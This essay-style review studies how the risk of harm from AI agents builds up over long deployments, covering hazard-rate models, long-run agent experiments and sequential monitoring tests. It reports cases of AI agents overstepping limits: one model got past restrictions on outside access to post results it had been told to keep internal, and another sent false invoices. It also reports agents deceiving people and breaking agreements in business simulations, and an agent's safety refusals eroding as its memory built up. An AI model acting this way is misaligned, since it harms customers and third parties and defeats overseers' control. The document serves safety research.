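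Risk can accumulate even if the system never changes. Suppose an AI system gives a harmful answer to exactly 1% of possible questions, and users choose their questions independently of which ones those are. The chance of at least one harmful answer in 100 questions is 63%. The risk grows even though the system is deterministic, because each new question could be one that it answers harmfully.

One way to avoid the confusion is to directly estimate the chance that a system will become dangerous during its planned use. But a rate per second is still useful to someone who can choose how long to run the system, or who expects better safeguards before most of the risk arrives.

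Both kinds of uncertainty probably matter for the operations agent. The developer may not know whether the agent has a serious flaw, and if it does, the flaw may cause harm only in some situations. A month without incidents is some evidence that the flaw is absent or rarely causes harm, but this evidence is weaker if the agent's state has changed during the month.

### From half-lives to falling hazards

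Most data on how failures depend on duration come from tests of whether agents complete their tasks, but task failure isn't the same as safety failure. The operations agent may do no harm if it gives up on a repair. It could also succeed at freeing up disk space by deleting the only backup, which would be an irreversible loss.

These data come mainly from the research organisation METR. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* defines an agent's time horizon as the length of the tasks it completes with 50% reliability. The length of a task is the time human professionals take to complete it, so a hazard rate calculated from these data is per minute of human work, not per minute that the agent runs.

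Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents fail at a constant rate for each minute that a human would take. The 50% horizon is then a half-life, as in radioactive decay, and

chance of success on a task of length t = 0.5^(t/h),

where h is the half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes half of one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. Ord suggested that a long task might consist of many subtasks, and that failing any one of them is enough to fail the task.

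The model also predicts that the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about one seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI model in METR's data at the time, the 50% horizon was 59 minutes and the 80% horizon was 15 minutes, or about a quarter as long. Ord considered this close enough to the predicted third, given the noise in the data.

Hamilton (2026) then fitted a Weibull curve, which allows the hazard to change during a task:

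chance of success on a task of length t = exp(−(t/s)^k).

Here s sets the time scale and k sets the shape of the hazard curve. If k is 1, the hazard is constant and the formula is equivalent to Ord's. The hazard rises if k is above 1 and falls if k is below 1. With k = 0.6, for example, the hazard ten hours into a task is about 40% of what it was after one hour.

Hamilton found k below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the strongest ones, and about 0.37 for humans. Larger models had a lower hazard overall but not a lower k. Hamilton cautioned that longer tasks also tend to be harder, which makes the effects of time and difficulty hard to separate.

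These results changed Ord's mind. In his February 2026 post *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he concludes that the hazard probably isn't constant. For the same 50% horizon, a falling hazard implies more success on much longer tasks and less on much shorter ones. Suppose an agent completes half of ten-hour tasks. With a constant hazard, it would complete 0.1% of 100-hour tasks, and its 99% horizon would be nearly nine minutes. With k = 0.6, it would complete 6% of 100-hour tasks, but its 99% horizon would be about half a minute.

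Hamilton's Weibull curve fits the data about as well as METR's own curve, with each fitting better for seven models. But Ord notes that the 99% horizon is 20 times shorter with the Weibull curve, so even the estimate at this level of reliability depends on a choice of formula that the data don't settle. A 1% failure rate would be very high for irreversible losses, and extrapolating to lower rates is even less certain.

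### Does success fall faster than a constant hazard predicts?

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Hamilton's. They tested ten open-weight models on 396 tasks, divided into four groups by how long a human would need, from up to five minutes to two hours or more. They ran 23,392 episodes, with three attempts at each task and two versions of the software around the model. Average success with the standard version fell from 76.3% on the shortest tasks to 52.1% on the longest.

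Khanal and colleagues argue that success falls faster than geometrically as tasks get longer, that is, faster than it would if the chance of an error were the same at every step. Their main evidence comes from two of the weaker models, Qwen3 30B and Mistral Nemo. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of the short tasks. They assumed that tasks in the 30-to-120-minute group have about four times as many steps, which predicts a success rate of 0.758⁴, or 33%, but the model completed only 22.2%. Mistral Nemo also did worse than predicted on tasks they assumed had twice as many steps.

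The rest of their results don't support a general rule. Eight of the ten models, including Mistral Nemo, did better than predicted on the 30-to-120-minute tasks, under the same assumption of four times as many steps. DeepSeek V3, one of the strongest models, completed 84.8% of them, against a predicted 74.5%. Average success was also slightly higher on the longest tasks than on the next-longest group.

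The study illustrates how hard it is to separate a task's length from its difficulty. Some document-processing tasks that take a human 45 to 60 minutes take an agent only four to eight actions, compared with 15 to 25 for software tasks that take a human the same time. From the shortest to the longest tasks, the average score for partial completion fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing.

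Khanal and colleagues also report that one model, GLM-4.5 Air, failed before finishing the first subtask in 1% of short episodes and 25% of the longest ones. They interpret this as a sign that errors lead to more errors. But an agent that fails this early hasn't had much time to accumulate errors, so the result may only mean that the longest tasks are harder from the start.

For all ten models that Khanal and colleagues tested, letting the agent keep notes during a task either made no difference to scores on long tasks or lowered them. This is evidence against assuming that the memory an agent carries forward makes it more reliable, although notes kept for a single task may be less useful than months of experience with the same servers.

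### Why success curves can't reveal the hazard within a task

Hamilton, Ord, and Khanal and colleagues all compare success on tasks of different lengths. Each task in these data has only one length, so the success rate for one-hour tasks comes from a different set of tasks than the success rate for ten-hour tasks.

A constant hazard can therefore look like a falling one, just as it did for the mixed deployments. Suppose that at every length, half of the tasks are easy, with a risk of 0.2% per minute, and half are hard, with a risk of 2% per minute. The agent completes 59% of one-hour tasks. If all tasks carried the same risk, it would complete 12% of four-hour tasks, but it completes 31%, nearly all of them easy. Someone who fitted a single curve to these results would conclude that the hazard falls as a task goes on, even though it is constant in every task. Ord had already warned of this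 effect in a footnote to his 2025 paper.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the curve can hide even a rising hazard. In Zhao's model, each task has a difficulty Z, and the agent completes a task of length t with probability

p = exp(−Z × (t/s)^k).

This is the Weibull formula with a separate difficulty for each task, so k now describes how the hazard changes within a single task. The difficulties can have any distribution, provided that it is the same for short and long tasks. METR's curve for the average success rate is

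S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the 50% horizon and β determines how steeply success falls. Zhao proves that tasks with shape k can produce this curve if and only if k is at least β.

The theorem holds because mixing tasks of different difficulty can make the average curve flatter than the curve for a single task but never steeper. To produce METR's curve, the average of exp(−uZ) over all tasks must equal 1 / (1 + c × u^(β/k)) for some constant c. If k is smaller than β, this expression has a slope of zero at u = 0. That slope is also minus the average difficulty, so the average difficulty would be zero and no task would ever fail. If k is at least β, there is always a distribution of difficulties that produces the curve.

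A curve with β = 0.8 is therefore compatible with a falling hazard (k = 0.8), a constant one (k = 1) or a rising one (k = 2). All three produce exactly the same curve, so more data of the same kind would not distinguish them. If β were above 1, the hazard would have to rise. β is above 1 when the 80% horizon is more than a quarter of the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is almost exactly on that boundary, with an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes.

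Zhao proves the same result for Weibull curves, so Hamilton's values are only lower limits on k within a task. In one simulation, Zhao gave every task a constant hazard but varied the difficulty between tasks. A Weibull curve fitted to the results had a k of 0.53, which is easy to mistake for a steeply falling hazard within each task. The low k for humans might also come from differences between tasks, or between the people who attempted them, rather than from a better ability to correct mistakes.

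### What repeated runs add

Running the same tasks more than once shows how much they differ in difficulty, which makes it possible to work out how the hazard changes within a task. Suppose an agent completes half of all one-hour tasks. If it always succeeds at some tasks and always fails at the others, it will succeed twice in a row at half of all the tasks. If all the tasks are equally hard, it will succeed twice in a row at only a quarter.

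In Zhao's model, the chance of succeeding twice at the same task is

p² = exp(−2Z × (t/s)^k) = exp(−Z × (2^(1/k) × t/s)^k),

if the two runs are independent given the task. This is the same as the chance of succeeding once at an equally difficult task that is 2^(1/k) times as long. With a constant hazard, succeeding twice at one-hour tasks is exactly as likely as succeeding once at two-hour tasks. With β = 0.8 and a 50% horizon of one hour, the results are:

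| Hazard within a task | Succeeds once at a one-hour task | Succeeds twice | Length of a single task with the same chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling (k = 0.8) | 50% | 33% | 2.4 hours |
| Constant (k = 1) | 50% | 36% | 2 hours |
| Rising (k = 2) | 50% | 43% | 1.4 hours |

If the hazard rises, tasks have to differ more in difficulty to produce the same average curve, so runs agree more. The quantity 1/k is the number of times the task length has to double for one success to become as unlikely as two successes at the original length. A value below one indicates a rising hazard. Zhao also proves, without assuming the Weibull formula, that the number of doublings is at least one if the average hazard up to each point in a task never rises.

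### What METR's repeated runs show

Zhao applied this method to two public releases of METR's data. The older release has 170 tasks and 41,629 runs, and the newer one has 228 tasks and 24,008 runs. They share 155 tasks. In the main analyses, no model's 95% interval for 1/k was entirely above one, so there was no evidence that the hazard falls within tasks.

Zhao found some evidence of a rising hazard. Runs that start together may fail together, for example because of a network problem, and this would make the tasks seem more different than they are. Zhao therefore also compared only runs from separate batches. In that comparison, the interval for 1/k was entirely below one for each of the five strongest models in the older release, which date from 2025. For GPT-5, the estimate was 0.30, with an interval from 0.12 to 0.54.

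The results from the newer release are less consistent. Only five of its ten strongest models had enough runs in separate batches, and three of those five had intervals entirely below one. When Zhao used all pairs of runs, nine of the ten had intervals entirely below one. But none of the ten did when the analysis included only tasks whose human times came from actual attempts rather than estimates.

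The method also depends on conditions that METR's data can't confirm. Runs in different batches could still share a cause of failure. The estimates assume that METR's formula correctly describes the average success curve and that long tasks have the same distribution of difficulty as short ones. If METR reran certain difficult tasks more often than others, that could also bias the results.

Zhao can interpret k as a change in the hazard over time only by assuming that a one-hour task is like the first hour of a longer task. Otherwise, a k above 1 might only mean that tasks get harder for agents faster than they get longer for humans. A ten-hour software project may require a more complicated design than ten one-hour fixes, so an agent could be more likely to fail from the first minute. Zhao concludes that separating the two explanations requires experiments with the same task at several lengths.

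The evidence against a falling hazard is stronger than the evidence for a rising one, and it matters more for the operations agent. A company shouldn't assume from METR's success curves that an agent becomes safer the longer it works. The curves also describe separate tasks, so even a precise value of k wouldn't show how the notes and permissions an agent carries from one task to the next affect its hazard over months.

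## What have long runs of AI agents shown that short tests missed?

To learn how months of notes, permissions and past changes affect an agent, researchers have to watch agents that keep them. Some have now run agents for days in real time or through a simulated year, and several of these agents failed in ways that short tests had not revealed. A failure can escape short tests for three reasons:

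- The agent had more opportunities to fail. Suppose the operations agent deletes the wrong file in 1 of every 10,000 clean-ups. A test with 1,000 clean-ups has a 90% chance of finding nothing, but a year with 20,000 clean-ups has an 86% chance of at least one wrong deletion. The failure rate per clean-up is the same in both.
- Carried-over state changed the rate. A clean-up may be riskier in month six than in a test because the agent relies on an outdated note about which folders it can safely empty.
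- The tests did not contain the task. If nobody tested clean-ups on a disk that two teams share, one well-chosen episode might have revealed the problem.

Repeating the failed task many times from a clean start would help separate these reasons. If the agent fails about as often as it did during the long run, state carried over from earlier in the run probably isn't the cause. Few researchers have made this comparison, so it is often unclear how much each reason contributed.

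### A model that kept trying

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a general-purpose model that had disproved a mathematical conjecture and was designed to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use under monitoring, the model behaved in unwanted ways that OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured, and the company paused access.

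In one incident, a model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told the model working on the contest to report its results only inside the company, but the contest's instructions were to post results publicly. The model spent about an hour finding a way past restrictions on outside access, then posted its result. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task.

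The number of attempts may explain much of the difference. If each attempt to get past a restriction has a 2% chance of succeeding, an agent that stops after one attempt gets past it 2% of the time, and one that makes 60 attempts does so 70% of the time. A test that ended after ten attempts would measure a success rate of 18%. Evaluators can correct for a test that ends too early by compounding the per-attempt rate, but this doesn't let them predict how long a new model will keep trying.

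OpenAI quickly closed the public entry, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record entries cite it. Publishing a training method did little harm, but if the model had posted a customer database, people would also have seen it before OpenAI closed the page.

The failure rate itself also seems to have changed with the length of the run. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long rollouts, or continuous stretches of work. After OpenAI trained a model to remember them, the model "remained aligned through longer rollouts". So the operations agent might obey an instruction never to delete backups in every one-hour test and still delete them in week three.

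OpenAI turned the incidents into new evaluations and found that improving the model's results on them led to safer behaviour in real use. This is evidence that test episodes can predict behaviour in long runs if they recreate the situations in which long runs go wrong. However, OpenAI changed both the model's training and its monitoring in the same period, and gives no figures for the separate effect of each. The company also recommends that tests match the length of real work as well as its content.

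The new monitor follows the whole sequence of actions, because each action can look acceptable on its own even when the user would never approve of the outcome. When OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and the company judged everything they missed to be low-severity. In one missed case, the model tried to connect to other employees' machines without a good reason.

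OpenAI then restored limited access and saw no serious circumvention of the safeguards over several weeks. It doesn't say how many sessions there were, so outsiders can't calculate an upper limit on the failure rate from this record.

### Fifteen days in a simulated town

Akkil and colleagues ran five copies of a simulated town for 15 days, with ten agents in each. Four of the towns each used a different model, and the fifth mixed all four. The rules banned theft, violence, arson and deception, but the agents had tools for stealing, punching and setting fires. An agent died if it ran out of energy or the others voted to remove it.

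| Model | Survivors in its own town | Violations per 100 actions, own town | Violations per 100 actions, mixed town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10 | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

In the Gemini town, crimes accumulated at a nearly constant pace for all 15 days, so the large total came from more opportunities at a roughly unchanged rate. A short test could have revealed this problem. At 5.3 violations per 100 actions, a test of 20 independent actions in the same town would have had a 66% chance of including at least one violation.

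The mixed town may be evidence that an agent's surroundings change how often it commits violations. The Grok agents there committed about a tenth as many violations per action as those in the Grok-only town. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the agents adapted to the norms around them, and conclude that developers should assess the safety of the whole system as well as the model. But the Grok-only town lasted just four days, and only three agents in the mixed town used Grok. The tenfold difference could also be partly chance, because agents using the same model differed by up to thirteenfold within the mixed town, where the three Gemini agents committed 7.8, 3.1 and 0.6 violations per 100 actions. According to *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026), whether incidents grow or fade as they spread between agents is an open empirical question, although one study found that they fade.

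Crimes in the mixed town rose quickly and then levelled off. Akkil and colleagues think the agents may have developed some restraint. But only three of the ten agents survived to the end, so there were also fewer left to commit crimes.

The towns diverged within the first week. Akkil and colleagues therefore think a long run's outcome could be predicted from its early days, which would make testing much quicker. However, they noticed the pattern after they knew the outcomes, and early crime counts alone would have predicted survival poorly. Nobody died in the Gemini town despite its many crimes, while everyone died in the GPT-5-mini town, which had few.

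The Claude town's record also depends on what counts as a failure. Its agents committed no crimes, but Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 deceptions, more than in any other town. In most of them, an agent told others it had no credits left and asked for some, although the town's records showed it still had credits.

These results come from one representative run per town. Akkil and colleagues ran each set-up several times and report that the general outcome was consistent but the numbers varied. They also chose cheaper models, and developers have since released much stronger ones.

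### Safety after memory accumulates

The clearest evidence that what an agent keeps from earlier tasks can change its failure rate comes from experiments that give it the same test with and without its memory. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025), a coding agent worked through three rounds of ordinary software tasks and saved the strategies it learned. The agent refused 99.4% of requests to write harmful code before these tasks, but only 54.4% with the saved strategies in its context. The share of requests that succeeded in getting harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

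An agent's behaviour can change suddenly. In a simulated customer-service job, Shao and colleagues ran an agent for 100 rounds and gave it ten test queries after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until it collapsed at round 60. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating for it, and concluded that refunds lead to high ratings.

A 50-round test of this agent would have found nothing wrong. If such a misleading experience has a 1% chance of occurring in each round, 39% of 50-round tests will contain at least one, compared with 97% of year-long runs with one round a day. This was a single run, though, and each check used ten queries, so one unsafe answer changes the measured rate by ten percentage points.

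In another experiment, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 histories by hand in which a shortcut had earned good feedback. Leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, followed the shortcut against the interests of the user or the company in more than 60% of cases. Without the histories, none of the models acted unsafely. Because the histories were written by hand, the experiment doesn't measure how often agents form such memories in real work.

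Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references instead of rules raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026) argues that even auditing or disabling an agent's memory isn't enough. For the operations agent, at least, clearing the notes would leave its permissions and the settings it had changed in place.

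Most of these tests were short. Shao and colleagues found the drop in refusals by starting ordinary test episodes with an accumulated memory. A developer who started each test without that memory could have missed the drop, however long the test ran.

Conditions outside an agent's memory can also change its behaviour. *State-Induced Risk Amplification of AI Agents*, a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper, proposes that an agent's actions can create a risky situation that makes further risky actions more likely. An experiment modelled on traffic monitoring confirmed that this can happen. The process resembles the three-state model of contamination, except that the change is in the agent's surroundings instead of its notes.

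### Ninety-five failures and no failure rate

Wang and colleagues traced errors through 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In the median run, the error that led to the failure occurred 18% of the way through, and the visible failure came much later. A test that stopped halfway would often end after the error had occurred but before anything looked wrong.

In 72% of the failed runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on the contradiction. Wang and colleagues give an example of an error that persisted. An agent that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner a question renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply.

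They also judged that restoring the agent's own state to the moment before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the task instructions or the stopping rule, so a restored agent would probably have repeated the mistake.

The study can't give a failure rate because it contains only failures. The 95 failed runs could have come from 100 attempts or from 100,000. For the same reason, it can't show how dangerous ignored evidence is. Of the 95 failed runs, 68 contained contrary evidence. If 20 successful runs also contained such evidence, a run with contrary evidence would have had a 77% chance of failing. If 500 successful runs did, the chance would have been 12%.

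The errors may appear early partly because of the method. Wang and colleagues recorded the earliest fault that contributed to each failure, and the earliest of several faults tends to come early in a run even if faults occur at random. If every run had three faults at random points, the median position of the earliest would be 21% of the way through the run. An error can also make a run longer, as with the 81 turns of waiting, so that the error falls within a smaller initial fraction of the run.

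An AI model identified the errors. In the 88 runs that also had a human label, its answer was within one step of that label 59% of the time, although the humans were looking for the decisive mistake rather than the earliest. Models are much better at recognizing an unsafe run than at finding the step where it went wrong. In *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 80 out of 100 for recognizing unsafe runs, but only 36 for locating the risky steps and naming the type of risk.

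The 95 runs are also weak evidence about agents that work for months. The two main groups had median lengths of only 33 and 9 steps. In 92 of the runs, no action affected a shared or outside system, so the agents had almost no opportunity to cause irreversible loss.

### Does every agent eventually violate safety?

Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) conclude in *SAFETYDRIFT* that every agent in their experiments would eventually commit a safety violation if left unsupervised. They recorded 357 episodes, averaging eight steps, in which Claude Sonnet worked on 40 simulated tasks of four types.

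| Type of task | Episodes | Episodes with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Code debugging | 67 | 3% |
| System administration | 90 | 4% |
| Data handling | 100 | 80% |
| Research and communication | 100 | 100% |

The overall rate is 52%, which doesn't match the rate for any of the four types. If a company tested the operations agent only on system administration and then made communication a tenth of its work, the expected rate based on these figures would rise from 4% to 14%, even if the agent and its memory stayed the same. The communication rate is probably too high, however, because the scoring rules can count an outside message as a violation if the agent has read sensitive data, even if the message doesn't contain any.

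The claim about every agent follows from how Dhodapkar and Pishori define an agent's states. They assign each step one of five levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. The level depends on the most sensitive data the agent has read so far, the most powerful kind of tool it has used so far, and whether its actions are reversible. The first two can't decrease during an episode. "Violated" is an absorbing state, which the agent can't leave, because actions such as sending an email can't be undone.

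They then estimated the chance of moving between levels at each step. In these estimates, agents never return to a lower level. An agent at the "critical" level has a 7% chance of a violation at each step and otherwise stays there. Agents at lower levels eventually either reach "critical" or violate safety directly. A violation is therefore certain in the long run, as it would be with any constant chance above zero.

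The model has no state for finishing the task safely, although 171 of the 357 episodes ended without a violation. If a critical agent also had a 7% chance per step of finishing its task, its chance of ever violating safety would be 50% instead of 100%. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that the 100% figure results from their design and that real agents finish their tasks and stop. They recommend using the chance of a violation within the expected length of the task.

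The model may not suit a long-running agent either, even though such an agent doesn't stop after one task. If the operations agent read a customer's file in January, the model would still classify the agent as exposed to sensitive data in December, even if nothing from the file remained in its context or notes. The 7% figure also combines all four types of task. In system administration alone, the estimated chance of a violation within five steps is below 5%, whatever level the agent starts from.

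Dhodapkar and Pishori built a monitor from these estimates, using a separate set for each task type. It caught 94.7% of violations in held-out episodes, on average 3.7 steps in advance, and wrongly flagged 11.8% of the safe episodes. But much of this success may come from knowing the task type. Flagging every data-handling and communication task would have caught 97% of the violations in the full set of 357 episodes and wrongly flagged 12% of the safe ones.

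### Running a business for a simulated year

Tests in which agents run a business have produced both failures and the best evidence of stable long runs. In *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025), models managed a simulated vending machine by ordering stock, setting prices and paying fees. Each task is simple, but every model had runs that derailed. Some models misread delivery schedules or forgot orders, and others fell into loops from which they rarely recovered. The failures had no clear connection to when the model's context filled up, so running out of space probably wasn't the cause.

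Newer models do much better. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs the business for a simulated year, which takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The run ends early if the model can't pay the $2 daily fee for more than ten days in a row. GPT-6 Astra led the September 2026 leaderboard with an average final balance of $15,515, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. The top models tended to use their tools at a steady rate throughout the year, with no sign of declining performance.

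These runs are good evidence that an agent can run for a long time without becoming less competent. They are weaker evidence about rare failures, because each average covers only five runs. Even if a model avoided bankruptcy in all five, the 95% upper confidence limit on its chance of bankruptcy would be 45% per run.

The balance also does not measure safety. Claude Opus 5 invented bids from rival suppliers while earning its $11,182, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). TechFeed reports that in a version where agents compete, Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. Five days before Andon Labs published these results, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deception among its recent models.

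The two findings are compatible if Anthropic's audit didn't include competition for profit. In that case, the audit missed the behaviour because of the tasks it used, and a short test with a rival and a supplier might have revealed it. But some deceptions take a long time to unfold. Futurism describes an earlier test in which Claude directed competitors to expensive suppliers and, several simulated months later, denied having done so. A test that covered only the referrals or only the denial could have missed the lie.

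Results for one model also don't reliably predict results for the next. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 engaged in less price-fixing than earlier Claude models and made lower profits. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that deceptive negotiation returned with the next model, Fable 5. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

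### Real businesses over three days

Agents have also run businesses with real money, though only for a few days. In *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), Bottleneck Labs gave each of seven agents $300, a computer and 72 hours, and told them to make as much money as possible. None earned any revenue. One agent collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and sent them unwanted messages. Another sent so many emails that its providers blocked them, then invoiced strangers for more than $12,000 for work it hadn't done. Bottleneck Labs immediately voided the invoices.

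The invoices show that an agent's earlier actions can create a task its testers didn't plan. A test that started with a working email account and ended before the block would not have created that situation. But the experiment ran only one agent per model, so it can't show how often this happens or whether the same agent would have sent false invoices from a clean start.

Almost every agent also chose to sleep for most of the 72 hours, and one slept for more than 40 hours without a break. Dividing failures by total hours would make these agents look safer than they were while working. If an agent is active for a third of a run and can't fail while asleep, its failure rate per active hour is three times its rate per total hour.

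In December 2026, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* gave newer models 15 real businesses to run. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each business started with $1,000 and that the rules prohibited unsolicited messages and required easy refunds. All 15 businesses lost money, between $18 and $503 each. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first with an average loss of $89 per business, although it spent little on advertising and sold nothing. Its small losses are weak evidence of how it would perform with many customers, because a business without customers has few opportunities to harm them.

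## Can sequential testing catch a raised failure rate before ruin?

A company can't find every failure of this kind before deployment, but it can monitor the agent afterward. Suppose the operations agent sometimes deletes data that is still in use, and the company can usually restore it from a backup. Each such deletion is a near miss, an observable, recoverable event that sometimes precedes an irreversible loss. The developer claims that at most 1% of the agent's steps are near misses, where a step is one change to the servers. If the rate rises above 1%, the company wants to find out before the agent deletes something that no backup covers. It also wants few false alarms, because each one interrupts the agent's work.

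### Why repeated checks spoil an ordinary confidence interval

If the company calculates a 95% confidence interval for the near-miss rate every day and stops the agent once the whole interval lies above 1%, it could stop an agent that is as safe as the developer claimed. A 95% interval has a 95% chance of containing the true rate only if the company decides in advance how many steps to observe and looks once. Each further look adds another chance of a miss. If the errors are normally distributed and the true rate never changes, the chance that at least one interval misses it is 14% after five equally spaced looks, 19% after ten and 37% after a hundred. In about half of these cases the interval lies too high, which is the error that could lead the company to stop a safe agent. With no limit on the number of looks, an interval is certain to miss eventually.

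Some researchers check whether their results are significant before deciding whether to collect more data. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, trace complaints about this practice back to the 1940s and cite a survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted to it. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) warns that AI developers will get too many false positives if they keep repeating an ordinary test of a model update and stop at the first significant result. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives a similar warning about stopping an evaluation once an estimate looks accurate enough.

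### A gambler who bets against the claim

A betting test lets the company look after every step. An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets against the claim that, whatever has happened so far, the chance of a near miss at the next step is at most p₀. Let X be 1 if the step is a near miss and 0 if it isn't. After each step,

new wealth = old wealth × [1 + λ(X − p₀)].

The number λ is the size of the bet. The gambler must choose it before each step but can use everything seen so far. It must lie between 0 and 1/p₀. At 1/p₀, a single uneventful step leaves the gambler with nothing, and a larger bet could leave a debt. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, also allow negative values, down to −1/(1 − p₀), to bet that the rate is below p₀.

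If the actual chance of a near miss at the next step is p, the gambler's wealth is multiplied on average by 1 + λ(p − p₀). As long as the claim is true, p is at most p₀, so this factor is at most 1 and no betting strategy can give the gambler an expected profit.

Ville's inequality turns this into an alarm. If the claim is true, then for any α between 0 and 1,

chance that wealth ever reaches 1/α ≤ α.

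To see why, suppose many gamblers play the same game and each stops on reaching $100. Their average final wealth can't exceed the $1 they started with. Nobody can have less than zero, so if more than 1% of them reached $100, the average would be above $1. An alarm at a wealth of $100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever being false, no matter how long the agent runs or how often the company checks.

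Jean Ville published the result in 1939. Glenn Shafer's 2021 article *Testing by Betting* argued for using a gambler's winnings as a general way to communicate statistical evidence. Work on deployed models now uses the same rule. For example, *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) tests whether a model's expected loss, given everything observed so far, ever exceeds a limit.

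The argument uses only the chance of a near miss at the next step, given the past, so the steps need not be independent. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas show that the guarantee holds even if an adversary sees each bet before choosing how the next outcome will be drawn, provided that the choice is consistent with the claim. An agent's notes, permissions and habits can therefore link its steps in any way without causing extra false alarms.

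In return, the developer has to make a strong claim, one that covers every state the agent reaches. Suppose the agent has a near miss on 0.5% of steps when its notes are in order, and on 20% of steps for a short time after a wrong entry. Its average over the whole run could still be below 1%, but the 20% rate would make the claim false, so an alarm would be correct.

### From 1% to 3%

Suppose that the claimed rate is 1% and the true rate is 3% from the start of the run. The bet that makes the gambler's wealth grow fastest is

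λ = (p − p₀) / [p₀(1 − p₀)] = 0.02 / 0.0099 ≈ 2.02,

which follows the same principle as the Kelly criterion. It multiplies wealth by 3 after a near miss and by about 0.98 after any other step. These factors are also likelihood ratios. A near miss is three times as probable at a rate of 3% as at 1%, and an uneventful step is 0.97/0.99 times as probable.

The logarithm of wealth grows on average by

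0.03 × ln 3 + 0.97 × ln(0.97/0.99) ≈ 0.0132

per step. Reaching 100 requires a total growth of ln 100, or 4.61, so the alarm comes after about 350 steps on average. The exact average is closer to 380, because wealth usually jumps past 100 instead of landing on it. The time also varies a lot. In roughly two runs out of five, the gambler still hasn't reached 100 after 350 steps, so a quiet monitor at that point is weak evidence that the agent is safe.

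The company doesn't know the true rate in advance, and a badly chosen bet can miss a large rise. A gambler who expects a rate of 10% multiplies wealth by 10 after a near miss and by 0.91 otherwise. At a true rate of 3%, this gambler loses about 2% per step and will probably never raise the alarm, even though the rate has tripled. The gambler can instead divide the starting dollar among several bets. If there are ten accounts of 10 cents each and one uses the best bet, that account needs to grow a thousandfold instead of a hundredfold. The alarm then takes about 525 steps at most, by the same estimate. Ramdas and colleagues describe such mixtures, and also methods that adjust the bet as the data come in.

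### Confidence sequences

The company can also run a separate game for each possible near-miss rate and discard a rate once the gambler betting against it reaches $20. The remaining rates form a 95% confidence sequence, which has a 95% chance of containing the true rate at every step of the run. An ordinary interval has that chance only at one step chosen in advance. *AV-AIVAT* (2026) uses confidence sequences to decide when to stop testing agents that play games with hidden information.

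The extra protection reduces precision somewhat. As with the 10,000 test hours, 10,000 steps without a serious failure give an ordinary 95% upper limit of 0.03% per step. A gambler who stakes everything on every step gets the same limit but goes bankrupt at the first failure and can't learn anything after that. A gambler who stakes half each time gets a limit of 0.06%. One failure would halve this gambler's wealth and raise the limit to 0.074%, compared with 0.047% for the ordinary method.

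These intervals assume that the failure rate stays constant, which may be false for an agent that carries over state. The test against a fixed p₀ doesn't need this assumption, so it suits a long run better.

### Ruin before the alarm

While the gambler's wealth grows, the agent keeps working. Suppose that one near miss in 50 turns into an irreversible loss because the backup is missing. At a near-miss rate of 3%, the chance of ruin is then 0.06% per step, and the chance of ruin within 350 steps is

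1 − (1 − 0.0006)^350 ≈ 19%.

If only one near miss in 500 is irreversible, it is about 2%.

| True near-miss rate (claimed: 1%) | Average steps to the alarm | Near misses in that time | Chance of ruin in that time, 1 in 50 irreversible | Chance of ruin in that time, 1 in 500 irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 4,200 | 63 | 72% | 12% |
| 2% | 1,180 | 24 | 38% | 4.6% |
| 3% | 350 | 10.5 | 19% | 2.1% |
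| 5% | 110 | 5.6 | 11% | 1.1% |

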